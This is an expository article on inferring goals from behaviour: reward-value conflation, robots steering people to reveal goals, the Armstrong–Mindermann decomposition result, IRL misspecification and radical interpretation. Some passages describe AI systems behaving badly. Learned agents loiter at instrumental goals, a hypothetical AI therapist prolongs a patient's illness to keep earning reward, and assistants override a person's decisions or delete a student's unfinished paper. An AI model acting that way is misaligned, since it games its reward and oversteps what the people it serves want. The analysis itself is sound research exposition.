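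Even the zero point matters if trips can end. In the original grid, adding 1 to the reward for every move would make the agent avoid the target, because wandering for ever would earn a discounted total of 10, more than reaching the target would. The unit matters when comparing how strongly two agents want something. But an observer who doesn't know β can't recover the unit even from a soft-optimal agent, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

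These results also assume exponential discounting, with the same factor γ for every step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people discount *hyperbolically*, so that a given delay matters more when it is close. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, yet prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate find that inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about such an agent's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

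### Means that look like ends

An agent's choice of action depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the future reward the action makes possible. Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning. This difficulty is also why an instrumental goal can look like a final one.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. Both explanations predict the same choices as long as vegetables are the only healthy food on offer, but they predict different choices once Alice is offered a healthy ice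 cream.

Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example that mistaking a means for an end can lead to the worst possible result, even though pursuing the means takes the agent in the right direction. In the *common state*, nothing happens and the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and arrives at the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, where it receives a large reward $M$ before returning to the common state. The aim is to maximise the long-run average reward per step.

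When ε = 0.01 and $M$ = 100, the best policy is always to move on, which yields an average of 0.97 per step. The last column below gives each state's value under this policy, which is how much better off the agent is starting there than in the common state.

| State | Reward | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The rewards of the two goals could hardly be more different, but their values are almost the same, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step away from 100. Now suppose that somebody's estimate of the reward mixes in a little of the value:

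$$\hat r = (1 - \kappa)\, r + \kappa\, V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ the value and κ the degree of *conflation*. At κ = 0.03, the instrumental goal appears to pay about 1.94 per step. An agent that stays there for ever gets 1.94 per step by this estimate, while one that keeps moving on gets only about 1, because it spends nearly all its time in the common state. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have. With these numbers, anything above about 2 per cent conflation is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if $M$ is large enough and ε small enough.

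Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching a promising state, but it subtracts that reward when the agent leaves, and an agent that stays gains nothing. With the conflated reward, the agent collects the reward again at every step. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to steer a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its goal. The program learned to circle the goal at varying distances without ever reaching it.

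Conflation can also arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe the usual method, in which people choose between two short stretches of behaviour and the program looks for rewards whose totals over each stretch explain their choices. But people also care about where a stretch leaves the agent. On a grid with treasure in the corner, they prefer a stretch that approaches the treasure to one that moves away, even if neither reaches it.

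Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that people judge a stretch by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and together connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so reward and value are completely conflated. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this learned reward traps the agent at the instrumental goal whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the learned reward mixes reward and value.

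Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to estimate reward and value as separate functions and use both to explain people's choices. This remedy is only as good as its model of how people choose, and errors in that model are part of the wider problem of inferring the goals of agents whose rationality is unknown.

Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. They think conflation is dangerous when an agent can't revisit the rewarding outcome often and can linger in a state that is valuable only for what it leads to, and the game meets both conditions. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time and never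 builds up to a cure, because a cured patient would provide no more reward.

Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. A learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value, but people's expectations about the future probably still influence it heavily.

### Steering people to a revealing choice

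An observer can't usually rebuild a person's surroundings like a maze, but someone who works alongside the person can influence which choices come up. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot do this. It starts with a list of goals the person might have and, for each goal, a *policy bank*, which is a collection of ways to pursue it. For a state $s$, the robot averages the policies in each bank and adds up how much the averages differ:

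$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\, \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $\bar\pi_{g_i}$ gives the average probability of each action under goal $g_i$, and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. A state where $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold is a *critical decision point*.

The averaging matters because people can pursue the same goal in many ways. Suppose an agent on a large grid is heading for one of two targets, both above it and to its right. For either target, half of the optimal policies go north from the agent's cell and half go east. The averages are identical, so the next step is no evidence about which target the agent wants. A robot that looked only for disagreement between policies might still wait to see that step, because policies for the same target often disagree there, and it would learn nothing. If the agent is directly between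 the two targets, with one above and the other below, all the optimal policies for one target go north and all those for the other go south, so a single step reveals which target the agent wants.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot and a simulated person took turns acting to make one of 30 dishes together, and only the person knew which one. The robot looked four moves ahead for actions that suited many recipes and led the person to a choice that helped reveal the dish. For example, if the dish might be a parfait or oatmeal, the robot fetched a spoon, which both need. This left fewer shared steps, so the person soon had to fetch either sugar or salt.

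A dish took an average of 18.7 steps with no wasted steps. With this method the pair took 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 for a robot that tried to learn as much as possible about the goal and 11.0 for one that acted on its current best guess. A version that ignored the person's earlier actions took 9.46 extra steps, because whether a choice is revealing depends on what has already happened.

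The researchers also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker had to work out which route the hider was following. When the hider saw the seeker, it made the same evasive manoeuvre whatever its route, so a seeker that gave chase kept seeing behaviour that fitted every route. With the new method, the seeker drove the hider towards a critical decision point and then moved out of sight, so that the hider resumed its route and revealed which one it was. In trials with real robots, this seeker caught the hider in about 27 time steps, while one that explored at random took 39 steps longer and one that gave chase took 24 steps longer.

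The physical trials of both tasks show that the method runs on real robots, but one of the researchers played the human, so the trials don't show much about how other people would react. The robot also needs a complete list of possible goals, and the method assumes that the person doesn't switch between them. If the person's real goal isn't on the list, a critical decision point may only make the robot more confident in a wrong one.

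## What can be inferred when the agent's rationality is unknown?

A chess player who gives away piece after piece and loses every game may want to win but be terrible at chess, or she may be good at chess and want to lose. If both explanations predict the same moves, watching more games won't show which is right. An observer who already knew her goal could work out how well she plans, or could infer something about her goal from knowing how she plans. With people and animals, an observer usually has to infer both at once.

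Armstrong and Mindermann study an extreme version of this problem, in which the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy $\pi$, so watching the agent would add nothing. The observer must *decompose* the policy by finding a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Any such pair is *compatible* with the policy.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof chooses the planner that returns the policy whatever reward function it is given. So if every planner is allowed, the policy rules out no goal. A chess player's moves are consistent with wanting to win, to lose, or to keep her king on a white square, depending on what mistakes the observer assumes she makes.

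An observer who can vary the environment can recover an optimal agent's goal almost completely. This method fails when the agent's rationality is unknown, because the agent could have a planner that returns its actual behaviour in each new environment whatever its goal.

### Predicting an agent and helping it

In physics, this kind of ambiguity is harmless. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but an engineer could use either and get the same answers.

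Goals are different because people also want to act on them. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps this person drinks coffee only out of weakness and would rather not. Or perhaps they "really" want heroin and are wrong to abstain, since people who try it go on to behave as if they want it. With a suitable account of the person's irrationality, both theories predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that believed the second would supply heroin.

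Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ordinary case, in which someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement. If the buyer is rational throughout, the purchase serves the buyer's goals. If the advertisement overrode the buyer's judgement, the purchase may work against those goals. Both explanations predict the purchase, so observing it doesn't show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that when an assistant correctly infers an irrational person's goal, it can often achieve more of that goal by taking over the person's decisions, because the person's own choices are suboptimal. They acknowledge that their formalism does not represent self-determination.

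We can put a number on the risk of acting on a guess. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best achievable return and the return the policy earns:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi},$$

where $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected return of π under the reward $R$. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then whatever policy the assistant follows,

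$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi',\,R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

There is always some goal for which the assistant's policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

This follows from comparing a reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. The policy's regret under $R$ is the best possible return minus its own return. Its regret under $-R$ is its own return minus the worst possible return, with all returns measured by $R$. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is at least half that difference.

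Suppose an assistant takes over the chess player's next game and can force any result. If she wants to win, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If she wants to lose, the signs are reversed. Forcing a win risks a regret of 2. Forcing a draw gives a regret of 1 either way, and no strategy guarantees a lower regret.

The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the worst case is likely. It is also the least original part of the argument. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 submission to the NeurIPS conference objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially the same result, and urged the pair to emphasise their argument about simplicity instead.

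### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

An observer who prefers simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, can usually draw inferences despite theorems that nothing can be inferred without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, if simplicity means short description length, this preference does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward and always returns the same policy, even though such a planner looks contrived.

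They construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the policy but leave out everything we would want to know about the agent's goal. The construction uses the greedy planner, which looks only at immediate reward, and $R_\pi$, which rewards the agent for doing what π does. The negative of a planner, $-p$, reverses the sign of a reward before planning with it, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$.

| Planner | Reward | What it means for the chess player |
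| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and these are simply the moves she makes |
| Greedy | $R_\pi$ | She likes making exactly these moves |
| Negative of greedy | $-R_\pi$ | She hates making exactly these moves, and always does what she hates most |

The proof that these pairs are among the simplest has two steps. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the one we would consider the true explanation. Applying the planner to the reward takes only a few more instructions, so

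$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1.$$

In the other direction, a program that prints π needs only a few more instructions to wrap it up as a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, the instructions are "ignore the reward and return this policy", so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2.$$

Together, these inequalities imply that the indifferent pair is at most $c_1 + c_2$ bits longer than any compatible pair, however good an explanation the latter is. The same argument works for the other two pairs, with slightly different constants.

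A similar argument gives every pair a twin with the opposite goal. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The reversal takes a few instructions to make or undo, so the twins' descriptions differ in length by at most a constant. If the chess player always picks the move most likely to lose, "wants to lose and plans perfectly" has the twin "wants to win and always picks the worst move". If she is a weak player who wants to win, her twin wants to lose but plans like a weak player who wants to win. We find this twin absurd, but its description is hardly longer than that of the weak player who wants to win.

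### How much can hide in a constant?

A few bits can matter a great deal. If a hypothesis of length $K$ gets a weight of $2^{-K}$, a hypothesis 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as probable. Compatible pairs all predict the same actions, so further observation cannot change the odds between them. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its twin and than each of the degenerate pairs, Occam's razor would strongly favour it, and everything proved so far would still be correct.

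The programming language therefore matters more here than it usually does in arguments about description length. In most uses of Occam's razor, data can eventually overcome a bad choice of language. Here, the language might favour one twin if finding the largest number is a basic operation, and the other if finding the smallest is.

The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the regret bound also asked Armstrong and Mindermann for an upper limit on the constant. They give no figure in the final paper. They call a language reasonable if the few operations in the proof add only an amount that seems intuitively low, and they note that choosing the best of several actions takes only a loop and a comparison in most languages. This is a fair defence of the claim that the lengths are close, but it doesn't show which pair is shortest.

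The problem remains when running time is counted as well as length. Any compatible pair is also a way of computing the policy, so it can't be much faster than the fastest way of computing it directly. The indifferent planner uses that direct method, and its reward of zero takes no time to calculate. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this pair remains among the best whether the measure adds the running time itself or only its logarithm. The same is true of the greedy pair and its double negative, given a planner that can recognise such a reward.

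They also consider more ad hoc rules. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help, because the simplest reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't rule out the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex can also fail, because a short rule could divide all situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other, splitting the complexity between planner and reward in almost any proportion.

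### Is the reasonable explanation any longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong explanation also depends on the claim that the pair people would consider reasonable is substantially longer than the degenerate ones. They label this claim a conjecture and can't easily formalise it, because formally defining "reasonable" would solve most of the problem.

A standard identity for description length shows what the conjecture amounts to. Let $\pi^*$ be the shortest program for the policy. Then, up to a constant, every compatible pair satisfies

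$$K(p, R) = K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi^*).$$

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to pick out the pair, given the shortest program for the behaviour. (The identity holds for programs that mark their own ends.) The conjecture is that this term is large for the reasonable pair.

The reasonable pair could be only slightly more complex than the degenerate ones. If the shortest program that generates someone's behaviour specifies what she wants and how she thinks, then the reasonable pair can be extracted from that program with little extra work. The degenerate pairs would then be little or no simpler, because each contains a program for the policy, and the shortest such program would itself contain the reasonable pair. Physics has degenerate explanations too. One could treat the entire history of the universe as its initial conditions and add a law that does nothing. This doesn't persuade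 anyone to give up on physical laws, presumably because the shortest description of that history uses them.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for the conjecture is that human irrationality is complicated. They cite an experiment on *anchoring*, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation of a person has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can use a reasonable pair to calculate the regret of the person's policy in every situation, which is a lot of numerical information. By contrast, the indifferent and greedy pairs imply no regret, and the double negative implies the same loss at every step.

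This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. Anchoring affects what people do, so the policy already includes the strength of the effect. The pair adds only the judgement that anchoring is a mistake and paying more for better chocolate is not, which might take few bits or many to specify.

Their evidence about human judgement is more relevant. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also affect what people say they value. If people who know the same facts about someone's behaviour disagree about her goals, the behaviour alone doesn't determine the reasonable answer. A program that prints one particular answer would then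 have to specify which one, but specifying one of a thousand equally reasonable answers takes only ten bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to goals without success. This failure is only weak evidence that no simple route exists, since a short program can be extremely hard to find.

The way brains work may be a better reason to believe the conjecture. The shortest program for a person's behaviour probably describes something like neurons and how experience changes them, and there is no reason to expect it to be divided into a goal and a planner. An observer who divides it that way would then be adding the division. The NeurIPS reviewer at first called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. Another reviewer complained that the paper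 made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment with people, and the final version still has none.

### Looking at how Alice decides

Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can distinguish between pairs of goals and decision procedures that behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

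She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and each explains the call.

Suppose we can read the program Alice runs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below a half, she wants Bob. But this inference relies on the variable labelled "probability of winning" actually representing that probability, and a brain has no such labels.

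Asking Alice about her motives doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour. A policy that covers everything she does includes her saying "I only want the money", and the indifferent planner returns that sentence along with the rest of her behaviour.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's own conclusion is that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation of behaviour could establish. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are is enough to establish how they ought to be. In terms of probability, the observer wants to know how likely the policy is under each goal:

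$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

Without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, this quantity isn't defined.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about what they are. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must already share some normative assumptions. Most of us would say that a losing chess player wants to win, because we assume that people who play a game usually want to win it.

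One approach is to build known human weaknesses into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with biases such as looking only a few steps ahead or discounting hyperbolically. Another approach is to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited time and memory, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. This would provide a principled set of planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that it would require human goals to match those of evolution, which they do not.

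An observer can also infer the wrong goal by assuming the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that believed this might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

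Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They admit this is a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular tasks. The assumption isn't enough by itself, because a planner that minimises the opposite reward can also be the same in every environment. So they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks.

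If an observer already knows some of an agent's goals, Occam's razor can help infer others. Suppose the chess player also loses at draughts, and the observer knows that she wants to win at draughts. A single bad planner with the goal of winning explains both losses. If she wanted to lose at chess, her planner would have to be bad at draughts but good at losing at chess, and such a planner takes longer to describe. The known goal is itself a normative assumption, but it can help with many other tasks.

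Shah and colleagues' planner is a neural network that takes a map and its rewards as input and returns a policy. When the person's goals are known for some tasks, they first train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until its policy matches the person's behaviour there. When no goals are known, they learn the planner and the rewards together, and push the planner towards optimality.

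Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people in small grids, who were variously overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted or prone to temptation. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, the best approach lies somewhere between learning everything and assuming everything. Better networks could change that conclusion, because the loss depends on how well a network can plan.

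When the observer knows the agent's bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

### How far does a wrong planner mislead?

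Since no model of human planning will be exactly right, it matters how quickly the inferred goal becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the agent uses one planner while the observer assumes another and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. They ask when this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or, more strictly, to rank all policies in the same order.

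If an observer assumes that an agent is perfectly optimal, any departure from the best actions leads the observer to the wrong set of possible rewards, because each pattern of best actions corresponds to a different set. Assuming a soft-optimal agent is safer. The next table shows this for the version of soft optimality that values each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards.

| What the observer gets wrong | Right optimal policies guaranteed? | Right ranking of all policies guaranteed? |
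| --- | --- | --- |
| The rationality parameter β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The transition rule | No | No |

The second row covers many kinds of carelessness. For example, an agent that takes a random action one time in ten isn't soft-optimal, but an observer who assumes it is will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, provided the agent treats equally good actions alike. The row doesn't cover systematic mistakes, in which the agent usually does the wrong thing. The chess player is making mistakes of this kind if she wants to win, and they are what psychologists usually mean by biases.

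These guarantees either hold or fail, so they don't show whether a small error in the discount factor has small or large effects. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, address this by measuring the distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, except in environments where actions make no difference. The same holds for errors in the transition rule.

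A small error in the assumed discount factor can make an inferred reward misleading, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out only under the assumed factor. Suppose an agent can go straight to the exit or pass through a middle room first. Its true reward is 1 for entering the middle room and 0 otherwise, and its discount factor is 0.9. An observer who believes the factor is 0.89 could infer a reward of 179 for entering the middle room and −200 for leaving it. Under the observer's factor, the detour is worth 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1, which fits the behaviour perfectly. But under the correct factor, the same inferred reward makes the detour worth 179 − 180 = −1, so an agent planning with it should avoid the room.

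The error in this example depends on huge rewards that almost cancel out. If the observer had ruled out any reward larger than 1, the mistaken factor could have changed the value of the detour by at most 0.01, so the observer could have made an error only where the two routes were nearly equal in value. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

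To illustrate an error in the transition rule, they use a grid with a slippery floor, where trying to move right takes the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of these steps. Another gives 2 for each diagonal step and −1 for the straight one, so it also averages 1. If both rewards reverse their signs for steps to the left, they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step is straight, the first reward makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

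Even an observer with the correct planner can infer the wrong goal if the record of the agent's behaviour is slightly inaccurate. An agent that barely cares which of two doors it takes chooses almost at random, so a tiny error in the recorded frequencies can make a slight preference for the left door look like a slight preference for the right. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward. Excluding small rewards doesn't prevent it, because a reward can consist of large numbers that nearly cancel out and so have almost no effect on what the agent does.

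These are all worst-case results, and a typical error may do much less damage. But observers often have to guess the quantities involved. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate recommend checking an inferred reward carefully before using it, and combining behaviour with other evidence of what the person wants.

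## What can be inferred when the agent's beliefs are unknown?

A hiker comes to a fork between two wells. The northern well has water and the southern one is dry, but she goes south. She may not want water, or she may want it badly and believe that only the southern well has water. Given suitable beliefs, her choice is consistent with any degree of thirst. This holds even if the observer knows that she always acts rationally on her beliefs, so the problem is separate from that of an unknown planner. The results on optimal agents avoid it because they evaluate a policy under the environment's actual transition rule, which leaves no room for mistaken beliefs.

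Watching her for longer may not help. If she reaches the dry well and walks on without turning back, perhaps she was never thirsty, or perhaps she now believes both wells are dry. An observer willing to attribute a new belief to her at every step can keep almost any account of what she wants.

### Radical interpretation

Philosophers call this problem *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means without a dictionary or prior knowledge of their mind. Donald Davidson, who introduced the term in 1973, was mainly interested in language. If a speaker points at a whale and uses a word we had taken to mean "fish", the speaker may think whales are fish, or the word may cover everything that swims. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that an interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together. He takes decision theory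 as a guide, since decision theorists try to infer beliefs and desires together from choices.

In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter with far more evidence than any real observer has. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the mass and charge of each particle, as well as his history and how all these facts depend on one another. From these facts, the interpreter must work out Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his words. One of Lewis's principles, *rationalisation*, requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational. By itself, this principle rules out very little, as the hiker example shows.

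His principle of *charity* adds that Karl believes and desires what we would in his place. The observer assumes that Karl learns from evidence as we do and shares our basic values, then works out what such a person would believe and want after living Karl's life. Suppose a prankster has turned the signpost at the fork, and the hiker has had nothing to drink since morning. Charity then suggests that she is thirsty and thinks the water is to the south. This version of charity allows for false beliefs when the evidence was misleading. An observer who instead tried to make as many of her beliefs true as possible could wrongly conclude that she didn't want water.

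Charity helps because it lets an observer use evidence other than the person's choices, such as the signpost, but it relies on the person being like us. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl did not belong to a kind of similar beings. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that charity can't be a requirement of interpretation. If it were, he says, scepticism about the external world could not arise, which is absurd. An observer can still use charity as a working assumption, but it may be false.

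Others conclude that there may be nothing definite to find. The indeterminacy thesis, which goes back to W. V. Quine, holds that there is no unique correct way to determine what someone means and believes (*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Different beliefs, same choices

Decision theory makes the trade-off exact. Suppose the hiker knows that only one well has water and chooses the path with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here are two explanations of her choice.

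| | Probability that the southern well is full | Value of southern water | Value of northern water | Expected utility of going south | Expected utility of going north |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She thinks the water is probably south | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| She prefers southern water | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both expected utilities are twice as high in the second row, so the two explanations predict the same choice. They would still predict the same choice if somebody halved the water in one well, or offered her a bag of gold worth 0.6 to her under the first explanation and 1.2 under the second.

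The same manoeuvre works for any choice under uncertainty. Let $p(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and $u(s,a)$ the utility of action $a$ in that state. For any positive weights $w(s)$, define

$$p'(s) = \frac{p(s)/w(s)}{\sum_{t} p(t)/w(t)}, \qquad u'(s,a) = w(s)\,u(s,a).$$

The weights cancel when we multiply probability by utility, so every action's expected utility changes by the same factor and the agent's choices stay the same. An observer can therefore pick weights that attribute to the agent any probabilities that don't rule out a state the agent considers possible.

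A theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage derives a single set of probabilities from an agent's choices if they are sufficiently consistent, but it assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever the state of the world. The hiker's choices can't show that this is true of her. If she prefers southern water and thinks the wells are equally likely to be full, an observer who assumes she values all water equally will wrongly infer that she thinks the southern well has a 0.75 probability of being full.

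A further problem, raised by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, is that beliefs inferred in this way may have nothing to do with what the agent has learned. It may be possible to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

The observer can separate the two explanations of the hiker's choice by arranging a situation in which her beliefs are hardly in doubt. Suppose someone drains both wells in front of her and tosses a coin to decide which one to refill. If she cares only about finding water, she should now be indifferent between the paths, but if she prefers southern water, she should still go south. The test still requires the small assumption that she believes the coin is fair.

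### A known goal and an unknown world model

It may be impossible to predict an agent's choice in a changed environment, even for an observer who knows exactly what the agent wants and knows that its beliefs fit everything that has happened so far. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the best action according to a *structural causal model*. Such a model has a rule for each variable that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors. An outside intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

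Bellot and colleagues call an agent *grounded* if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything observable after each available action in the training environment. The observer also knows these probabilities, which requires the agent to have tried every action at least occasionally.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see a patient's type. The system is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers in training, and who would recover with the second drug according to two world models, A and B.

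| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Training: tablet | Training: injection | A, fixed: tablet | A, fixed: injection | B, fixed: tablet | B, fixed: injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
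| **Recovery rate** | | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Both models imply the results in the training columns, so a system with either model gives the injection in training. Once the second drug holds blood pressure at level 1, a system with model A still gives the injection, but one with model B switches to the tablet. The models must give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They can differ on the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond at that level.

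Among the training patients with blood pressure at level 1, all recovered with the injection and half with the tablet. This advantage for the injection may not hold for the other patients when a drug puts them at level 1, because the hidden factors that put the training patients there may also affect how they respond to treatment.

### When can the observer rule out an action?

The observer can rule out an action if another is better in every world model that fits the data. Suppose that the intervention fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, that success ($Y = 1$) is all that matters, and that the agent sees nothing about the individual case before it acts. An action $d^*$ can then be excluded exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

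$$P_d(Z = z,\, Y = 1) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Z = z,\, Y = 1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z = z).$$

The left side is the success that $d$ is sure to achieve, from cases that already had $Z = z$ in training. The right side is the most success that $d^*$ could achieve, if it succeeded in every case that the data don't cover. When no pair of actions satisfies the condition, Bellot and colleagues can always construct two models that match the data but differ in which action is best.

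In the medical example, 40 per cent of patients were already at level 1. All of them recover with the injection, so its recovery rate is at least 0.4. Half of them, or 0.2 of all patients, recover with the tablet. The other 60 per cent of patients might all recover with the tablet too, which would make its recovery rate 0.8. The injection's advantage could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in model B. The tablet's advantage is lowest if only that half recover with the tablet and everyone recovers with the injection, which gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lower limits are negative, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

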